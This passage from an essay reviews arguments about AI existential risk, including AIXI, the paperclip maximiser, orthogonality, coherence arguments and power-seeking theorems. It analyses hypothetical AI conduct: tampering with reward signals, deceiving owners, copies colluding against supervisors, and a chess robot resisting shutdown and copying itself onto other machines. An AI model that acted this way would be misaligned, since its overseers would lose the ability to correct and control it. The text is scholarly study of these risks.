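I expect critics to attack the assumption about the robot's starting beliefs, and they have good reason to. In AIXI, program lengths determine those beliefs, and reward is the final goal by stipulation. A system trained with rewards might not pursue reward at all. Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways to escape the argument, including imitation learning and myopia, which means caring only about the near future. Myopia helps a good deal in the robot's case. With two steps instead of 100, the test is worth running only if the signal hypothesis has a probability above about 9%.

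### Unlimited computation

The most obvious objection to AIXI is that no machine could run it, however fast. The formula sums over all programs, and no procedure can determine in general whether a program will ever produce the required output. Muehlhauser and Hibbard accept that this puts the original AIXI outside exploratory engineering, which deals only with what physics allows. One rough approximation of AIXI has played Pac-Man. Muehlhauser and Hibbard turn to variants that are computable because they assume the environment contains a finite amount of information, and the results about tampering do not depend on infinite computation.

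That reply is correct, but a finite computation can still be far too large for any computer. A better reply is that the tampering result depends on three conditions. The agent's objective must depend only on its inputs, there must be some way to tamper with those inputs, and the agent must find it. Unlimited computation guarantees only the last condition. Without it, the conclusion weakens to "the agent will tamper if it discovers how", which is still a reason to worry about capable machines.

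Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for modest gains. They also describe training a large model to predict internet text as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's universal prediction, and suggest adding explicit planning to get a general agent. Whether today's AI agents come close to this design is an open question. They compare AIXI with thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern combustion engine.

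The comparison is also a reason not to read AIXI as a description of real machines. Thermodynamics limits how efficient an engine can be, but a real engine has faults that the ideal one lacks, and so would an approximate AIXI. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies an agent that plans with an imperfect predictor. Because the agent decides which situations its predictor will face next, planning can lead it towards situations where the predictor is too optimistic.

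Suwandi proves a limit on the error in an agent's estimate of a plan's value. If a plan has a 1% chance of leading somewhere more than ten times as common under the plan as it was in training, and the predictor's training error is 0.001 bits per episode, the estimate is off by at most about 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the chance is 40%, the limit rises to 0.46 and is of little use, however small the training error. Prediction error can also be much worse in complicated environments. Each extra bit in the shortest description of an environment can double the excess error, so ten extra bits can multiply it by about a thousand. An agent could cause harm through these ordinary mistakes without ever considering tampering with its reward.

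### The choice of prior

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. In the miniature case, a different universal machine might need 6 bits for the 5-bit program. The weights would then be 8/9 and 1/9, action A would score about 8.9 and B about 5.6, and the agent would pick A. For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters, because one universal machine can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines adds only a fixed number of mistakes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

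Their main example is the "dogmatic prior", which is built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The universal machine is chosen to make one environment very probable. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. While the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment produces the same observations and rewards as the normal ones, so no evidence counts against it. For instance, a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly earns an average reward of 1/3. If the punishing environment has a weight of 0.91, deviating is worth at most 0.09, so AIXI sticks with the policy forever, even though flipping a coin would earn an average of 1/2.

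AIXI's supporters could also cite its Pareto optimality, meaning that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, because for any policy and any given rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. They conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of universal Turing machine, although it may still serve as a gold standard.

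The machines in these proofs are surely unnatural, as one reply points out, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Defining it as a machine that a short program on some reference machine can imitate leaves the same problem of choosing the reference machine. Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent, BayesExp, which eventually performs well on average whatever the machine, but it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

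Arguments about existential risk cannot assume that every AIXI would take over its reward channel, because some versions do nothing as long as that earns enough reward. The assumption requires a prior that leaves the agent willing to try things. Most people building a useful agent would want such a prior, but some pessimism, milder than that of the versions that do nothing, might be worth having. Suwandi discusses Golden Handcuffs, a 2026 proposal by Ebtekar and Cohen for an agent that makes pessimistic predictions and hands control to a mentor depending on the value it expects.

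### An agent outside its world

AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who plays a video game. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and never has to think about himself. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change and is too small to hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so the world can damage her and she can alter herself. AIXI is like Alexei. It considers only computable worlds but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI.

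How much it matters that AIXI sits outside its environment depends on the conclusion being drawn. Even from outside, AIXI could learn that deceiving its owner brings more reward than working. But for their result about survival, Ring and Orseau had to put the agent's code into the environment, because until then the agent had nothing to protect.

Moving part of the agent into the world can change what the best behaviour is. AIXI has a perfect memory that nothing in its environment can alter. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, made memory part of the environment and found that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. A guessing game shows how this could happen. The agent wins if it names the side of a coin that its opponent has chosen, but the opponent can wipe the agent's memory and replay the round. A deterministic agent, however intelligent,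 repeats its answer, so the opponent can choose the other side and win. An agent that guesses at random still wins half the time.

An agent that reasons about itself can face a stranger problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it can prove that this brings more. Suppose it proves that taking the $10 would bring nothing. It then takes the $5, so "the agent takes the $10" is false. In standard logic a false statement implies anything, including that taking the $10 would bring nothing. Löb's theorem, which concerns what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, shows that the agent will find this proof if it searches long enough. AIXI avoids the problem because it doesn't reason about itself.

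In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried the most direct repair. Their "joint AIXI" uses the same programs to explain both its own actions and its observations. They proved that it can fail even in a world that only echoes each action back. If an adversary chooses the actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of echoes can shrink to zero. Nobody knows whether it would ever choose such actions itself. A standard rescaling of the probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

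Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed in 2015. Reflective AIXI gives the agent and its hypothetical worlds access to the same "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can also consult the oracle. The agent's hypotheses can then include worlds that contain agents like itself.

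*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser, Hutter and colleagues (2025), builds on AIXI with agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The difference shows when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. An embedded agent expects the copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Such cooperation could be good for people, but copies might also cooperate against whoever is supervising them.

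These agents still have unlimited computing power, unlike Emmy, whose mind is smaller than her world. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

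## The paperclip maximiser and its two assumptions about design

AIXI pursues reward because Hutter wrote reward into its formula, but in the best-known thought experiment about AI, the machine has a goal that nobody meant to give it. Bostrom introduced this machine, the paperclip maximiser, in 2003, in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One difference was that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no urge to free itself, or it could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal.

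The machine appears again later in the paper, this time as the result of an accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't explain the mistake or mention anybody dying, though people probably couldn't live on a planet covered in factories. He still concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people build a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

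The story shows that a machine can do harm without malice. The paperclip maximiser would kill people because they live on land and use materials that it could turn into factories, not because it hates them or wants to rule them. A silly goal helps to show this, because a reader could blame the deaths on a goal such as winning a war, but there is nothing sinister about making paperclips. Minsky's example of a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis shows the same thing.

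Written out as an argument, the story goes like this:

1. People build a superintelligence.
2. Its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.
3. It acts as an expected-utility maximiser, with utility equal to the number of paperclips.
4. The plan with the highest expected number of paperclips uses up what people need to live.
5. Nobody can stop the machine from carrying out this plan.
6. Therefore, humanity dies out.

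Premises 2 and 3 describe the design. A storyteller can stipulate them, as Hay did for the stamp collector, but anyone who wants the argument to apply to machines that people might really build has to defend two more general claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The other is that a capable AI would act as an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goal happened to be. (Premise 4 needs its own argument about which means are useful for most goals, and capping the goal at a million paperclips is an obvious repair with problems of its own.)

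### Any goal with any intelligence

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point represents an agent with that combination, and the thesis is that nearly all of these agents are logically possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

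He argues that people have a poor sense of how much minds could vary because the minds they know best are all human. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian, seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, since it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these.

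The rest of the case depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at planning, because that skill can serve any goal. For example, a program that finds the fastest route across a city is as useful to a bank robber as to an ambulance driver.

The natural objection is that a clever enough machine would come to believe that killing everybody is wrong, and that this belief would change what it wants. But the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining, for example, will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could believe every truth about morality and still make paperclips.

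Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, so Bostrom describes ways the thesis could be true even if they are right. The machine might have a standing desire for paperclips strong enough to override any motive that came from a belief. It might be highly intelligent without having the motivating beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires, and still steer the world towards paperclips.

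Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be superb at planning, and the thesis is only about planning. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* likewise describes the thesis as a narrower version of Hume's, with "intelligence" and "final goals" in place of "reason" and "morality", and suggests that "efficiency" would be an even better word than "intelligence".

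### Two senses of "intelligence"

The narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also exposes the wider argument to an objection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for existential risk to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between them. In the first premise it means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

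Müller and Cannon argue that using either meaning of "intelligence" throughout would not repair the argument. In the instrumental sense, game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already have superhuman intelligence at chess and Go, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to consider options outside the game, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this with the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

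Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who warn about AI risk expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal". This limit seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon, who ask what would stop a program that can reason about being turned off from also reflecting on its goal.

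The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, where he argues that there is a good reason for the line and that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The program can consider either thought. The first is true, and acting on it wins more games. To evaluate the second, the program needs a measure of utility, and the only one it has is the number of games it wins. If killing all humans leaves that number unchanged, killing them has exactly zero utility, so the second thought is false. More intelligence would make the program less likely to accept it, just as more intelligence makes anyone less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese.

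The same reasoning explains why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. Suppose it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, and expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its present goal and a thousand if it switches. It has to compare the two futures by its present goal, so it doesn't switch. Bostrom made this point in 2003 to reassure people that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately stop being friendly, because a true friend wants to go on caring about you.

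Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't outgrow its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". This is true by definition, but it leaves open whether real machines will have final goals in this strict sense. Humans may not have them. Bostrom accepts that they have competing drives and perhaps no top goal, and that his argument about friends need not apply to humans. Häggström admits "a bit of circularity", because the possibility of stable final goals is part of the theory he is defending.

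Häggström's reply rescues the argument from invalidity, but only for a machine that judges every thought by a single measure, as premise 3 says the paperclip maximiser does. Müller and Cannon's question about where reflection would stop is still a good one for a machine with a looser mixture of motives.

Even a strict maximiser would sometimes change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The captor offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that advanced AIs might often change their goals to bargain, make credible promises or resist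 blackmail, and that in a highly competitive environment they might all end up with nearly the same utility function. Intelligence would then influence goals, which conflicts with a strong reading of the orthogonality thesis. A goal that helps an AI bargain with other AIs would not necessarily be good for people.

### Whether moral truth would help

The reply to Müller and Cannon would also fail if any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to act morally. Häggström calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires three contested views to be true together: there are objective moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act accordingly. He is sceptical but thinks it would be wrong to give the combination a probability of zero.

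Moral realism and moral internalism are both fairly popular among specialists. The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. In its strong form, internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If both views are true, a superintelligence seems bound to be moral, since it would presumably know the moral facts if anyone could.

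Dung argues that this misreads internalism. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and be completely unmoved by their conclusions. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they do deny that the professor's statements express genuine moral judgements. In the same way, a machine could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everybody into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that the machine hadn't made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting".

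Objective morality might not favour humans either. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about the possibility that pleasure is all that matters morally. A machine that acted on this would have strong reason to convert matter into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machine would convert the rest of the accessible universe.

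### Possible goals and likely goals

None of this makes it likely that anyone will build a machine that cares only about paperclips. Bostrom wrote in a footnote to the 2012 paper that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be very hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people have gone from thinking hostile AI is possible in theory to thinking it is likely, and so may have given work on AI too high a priority. This step is easy to take because Bostrom's paper also claims that, in practice, it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with humanlike values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal down. It is less obvious for a system that learns from human writing and human ratings, because nobody writes down a final goal for it.

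The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations may be so closely tied to learning in general that developers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. Dung points out that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it would make a moral superintelligence likely rather than necessary, though it would still matter a good deal to a forecast of the risk. Dung replies that a machine could have moral understanding without moral motivation. That is true, but the two might still tend to develop together, and only evidence about training could settle whether they do.

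Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that a system's skill doesn't determine its goal. Developers can train a system to score highly on almost any reward function, provided that rewards are not too rare, and sometimes the result is absurd. Dung mentions systems that play video games by going round in circles forever because circling earns points. Skill and goal are clearly separate in these cases, but a game score is a narrow target. Dung leaves open whether developers could use an equally wide variety of rewards to train a system that handles a broad range of complicated real-world tasks. If they couldn't, broad ability would limit the goals such a system could have. A system trained with rewards also may not end up pursuing reward.

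Häggström describes a middle position that he credits to Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk. An AI that revises its goal over time may eventually settle on one. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could settle on almost any goal, and the Moral Realism Tall Order that it could settle on only one. In the middle position, there might be a moderate number of goals on which an AI could settle, and an AI that started with a goal similar to one of these would move towards it. Developers would then need to find out which of these goals are good for people and give the AI a starting goal close to one of those.

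### The money pump

Premise 3 assumes that the machine chooses by maximising expected utility, and here too it helps to ask why a real AI would do so. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a well-known defence of the idea, opens with the question of why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. The usual answer, known as a coherence argument, is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values, and a sufficiently advanced agent wouldn't do that.

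The simplest illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers pins to clips, staples to pins, and clips to staples, in each case strongly enough to pay 1 coin for a swap. It starts with a box of clips and 10 coins, and a trader offers it one swap after another:

- It pays 1 coin to swap the clips for pins and has 9 coins left.
- It pays 1 coin to swap the pins for staples and has 8 left.
- It pays 1 coin to swap the staples for clips and has 7 left.

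The agent is now 3 coins poorer and holds the same box of clips. After two more rounds it has 1 coin. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to rank staples above pins, pins above clips, and clips above staples.

Ruling out circles is only part of what it takes to be an expected-utility maximiser. According to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, it is possible to represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

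- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when the chance of C is high enough.

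The coherence argument therefore depends on three claims. The first is that an agent that breaks any of these conditions can end up with a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. The second is that advanced AI would avoid such strategies. The third is that knowing a machine is an expected-utility maximiser tells us something about how it will behave. Critics have disputed all three.

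### Twitching robots and trips to Paris

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed the last of these. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) reconstructs the argument, which starts from the claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches on the floor perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to anything else. Even the money pump can fail to show a mistake. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up back at the starting point with less money, but the traveller wanted the trip. Since some behaviour is harmless, and all behaviour maximises some utility function, the fact that a machine maximises expected utility can't by itself imply that it is dangerous.

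This is logically right, and even a critical reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts it as "technically sound". Grace gives the best answer, which is about probability. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits a machine's behaviour, but the machine's real preferences may conflict. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it only wanted the user to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

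Grace describes several pressures towards coherence. The agent may reform itself, its designers or its training may select for success, and coherent competitors may do better. Agents that start out caring about ordinary things like money or clicks will probably come to pursue them more consistently, and very few will end up caring about an exact sequence of twitches. Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Humans, for example, still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

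Even strong pressure would remove only waste. A machine that cares about keeping its promises as well as about paperclips can be perfectly coherent, and no trader can pump money out of it just because it refuses to lie. Premise 3 assumes that utility depends only on the number of paperclips, which doesn't follow from coherence. An argument about training might support that assumption. For example, a system is more likely to care only about results if developers grade it only on results.

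### The egg and the wedding album

Another objection, made by Thornley (2023) in *There are no coherence theorems*, is that none of the results people usually cite states that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker could exploit someone with inconsistent probabilities, constrain only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

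Completeness is the questionable assumption. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness and so can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

An agent with preferential gaps can be money-pumped, but it can easily avoid this. An agent that has the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, since it doesn't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone for the same reason, losing a dollar. Nothing forces it to make the second swap, however. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. Having turned down the egg with the dollar, the agent then refuses the egg alone and keeps the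 album. Thornley argues that an agent that can foresee the trades on offer never has to act against its preferences to follow this policy, and that the policy protects it from every money pump of this type.

In the comments on Thornley's post, a critic offered a small theorem to show that coherence theorems do exist. Suppose an agent can name the price it would pay for any switch between two situations, and no trader can drain its money through a series of switches. If it would pay to move from the first situation to a second, and from the second to a third, then it must demand payment to return to the first, or the trader would profit from the round trip. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. The critic had also noted that naming a price for every switch already assumes something like completeness.

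By the end of the exchange they largely agreed on the mathematics, and Thornley accepted that a theorem holds for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. A defender of premise 3 should therefore argue for completeness directly. One argument is that developers often train systems with a single number as the reward, which puts all outcomes on one scale. But the trained system's preferences might still have gaps, for the same reason that it might not pursue reward. Thornley's objection makes completeness a question about how training works, which the theorems don't cover.

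### The price of consistency

An advanced AI also probably would not bother to make itself immune to every money pump. When three directors vote on three factory sites, their majority preferences can easily form a circle. If the first ranks the sites A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Companies face fierce competition and still let their boards vote, presumably because hardly anyone is in a position to exploit such circles. To exploit one, a trader would have to know the agent's preferences, control the goods it wants and keep making offers. Someone who wanted to cheat an AI would probably find it easier to lie to it, and consistent preferences would not protect it against lies.

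Consistency also takes a lot of computation. No real computer can calculate expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world, and computation used to remove circular preferences can't be used to learn about, for example, the stock market. An AI that designs its own successor might even have a reason to keep a circle. Removing it would mean dropping one of the AI's own preferences, and the successor might then spend money on something the AI doesn't want.

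These are good reasons to doubt that any AI will be an exact maximiser. A defender can make the weaker claim that AI will come closer to maximising as it becomes more capable, especially in situations that come up often or where mistakes have serious consequences. That is enough for most of the paperclip argument, because a machine that wastes 3% of its steel on pointless swaps will still turn the rest into paperclips.

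### What each premise supports

The arguments for orthogonality strongly support the claim that a machine could be superb at planning and care only about paperclips. The argument that it would keep this goal applies only to agents that judge everything by one final goal, and even for them it has exceptions, such as the ultimatum.

Coherence arguments support the weaker claim that an AI will probably come to act roughly like an expected-utility maximiser if it has complete preferences about outcomes and if it or its developers tend to correct waste. A forecast would also require knowing which preferences training produces and how far they concern outcomes. The experiments with game-playing systems are some evidence that a highly skilled system can pursue a pointless goal, but they are weak evidence about systems that have learnt from human writing.

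## Instrumental convergence, from informal argument to theorem

The paperclip argument also needs the premise that the plan producing the most paperclips uses up what people need to live. The usual support for this premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. People first argued for this claim by imagining a chess robot. Researchers later proved a version of it as a theorem, which is more exact but covers less.

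### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and guard its goals against change. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any design unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, so it will break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Its goal gives it no reason to care whom it harms. It will also resist changes to its goal, for the same reason as the paperclip maximiser. Omohundro allows some odd exceptions, such as an AI that adopts a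 desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, so that rivals who can see its goals will leave it alone.

The argument about self-protection is easy to follow, and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that a nine-year-old nephew understood it easily. But the argument assumes that the robot's goal extends beyond the current game. If a program's only goal is to find the best move in the current position, being allowed to play tomorrow doesn't help it achieve that goal. And, as with the coffee robot, resisting makes sense only if the robot expects to gain more than it loses by trying.

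Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five convergent instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He calls them convergent because achieving them would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference because whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on what it would require, the risks and the alternatives, as well as on how useful it would be to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

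### Three final states against one

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced the chess robot with an agent whose goal is unknown. They asked whether people who worry about power-seeking machines are merely projecting human instincts onto the machines, as LeCun and Zador had suggested in the coffee-robot debate.

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. The discount rate, γ, sets the weight given to later rewards. At 0, only the next step's reward counts, and near 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

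Suppose that one action shuts the agent down for good, and the other keeps it on and lets it move to any one of three final states, where it then stays. A patient agent will go wherever the reward is highest, since it will spend nearly all its time there. Counting shutdown, there are four final states. If we draw their rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each has a 1/4 chance of having the highest. Shutdown is therefore optimal for a quarter of reward functions, and staying on is optimal for three quarters, because it leads to three of the four final states.

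The theorem doesn't rely on any one distribution. For example, the rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Whatever the four rewards are, shutdown can never be favoured in more assignments than staying on, because swapping its reward with A's turns each assignment that favours shutdown into a different one that favours staying on. In this example, the swap pairs the six assignments that favour shutdown with the six in which A has the 10, leaving 12 in which B or C has it.

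Turner and colleagues prove this for any environment in which the options on one side "contain a copy" of the options on the other, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

They also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

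POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. E averages over the possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, shutdown has a power of about 1/2, the average of one random reward, and staying on has a power of about 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

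In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner admitted that one of the first results was "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. In the later version, optimal agents do not seek power in this sense by definition, since it includes a case where the action that gives more power is often not the optimal one. One action leads towards three final states, and another leads towards only two of the same three. The first gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions because it is the shorter route to the two states that both actions can reach.

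Turner and colleagues apply their results to the video game Pac-Man, in a situation where a ghost on the left can catch the player and end the game. Under most reward functions, a patient agent avoids the ghost because staying alive lets it reach thousands of other final situations, even though most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

### From a count to a probability

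The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite world whose state it can always see, and that its rewards depend only on which states it visits. The result also depends on the agent's patience. With γ at 0, the agent is as likely to choose shutdown as to stay on, provided the state it enters by staying on has a reward drawn in the same way as the rest. A patient agent gains hardly any power from a choice it can reverse in one step. When two states can each reach the other in one step, their powers differ by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, or 0.01 when rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99.

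The assumption about goals is the important one for existential risk. As a statement about how many rearrangements favour staying on, the theorem needs no assumption about which goals are likely. But to conclude that a real agent would stay on with a probability of three quarters, one has to treat all 24 rearrangements as equally likely, and training could easily make them unequal. Suppose that some share of training runs produces an agent for which shutdown is the best outcome, and that the rest produce agents with random rewards as before. The chance that the agent stays on is then:

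| Share of runs with a shutdown-friendly goal | Three other final states | 999 other final states |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 37.5% | about 50% |
| 90% | 7.5% | about 10% |

The theorem holds in every row. Adding hundreds of final states changes the count a lot, but it can never raise the chance of staying on above the share of runs in which training failed to produce the intended goal.

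Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. They also caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Other decision rules and trained agents

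Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its goal can change which outcome it brings about. The four-state example shows why this is enough. An agent that chose the outcome with the lowest reward would also stay on in three quarters of cases, since the lowest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the four states. An agent that picked at random between its two best outcomes would stay on just as often. A procedure that always shuts down, regardless of its reward function, is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

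This makes the theorem more general, but it also shows that the figure of three quarters comes almost entirely from ignorance about the goal, and very little from the agent's intelligence.

The extension also does not show that a trained system ends up with the goal its designers set in training. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only to the extent that trained systems optimise the reward function from their training. This is a serious limitation, since they may not pursue reward at all.

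Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring training into the model. They assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

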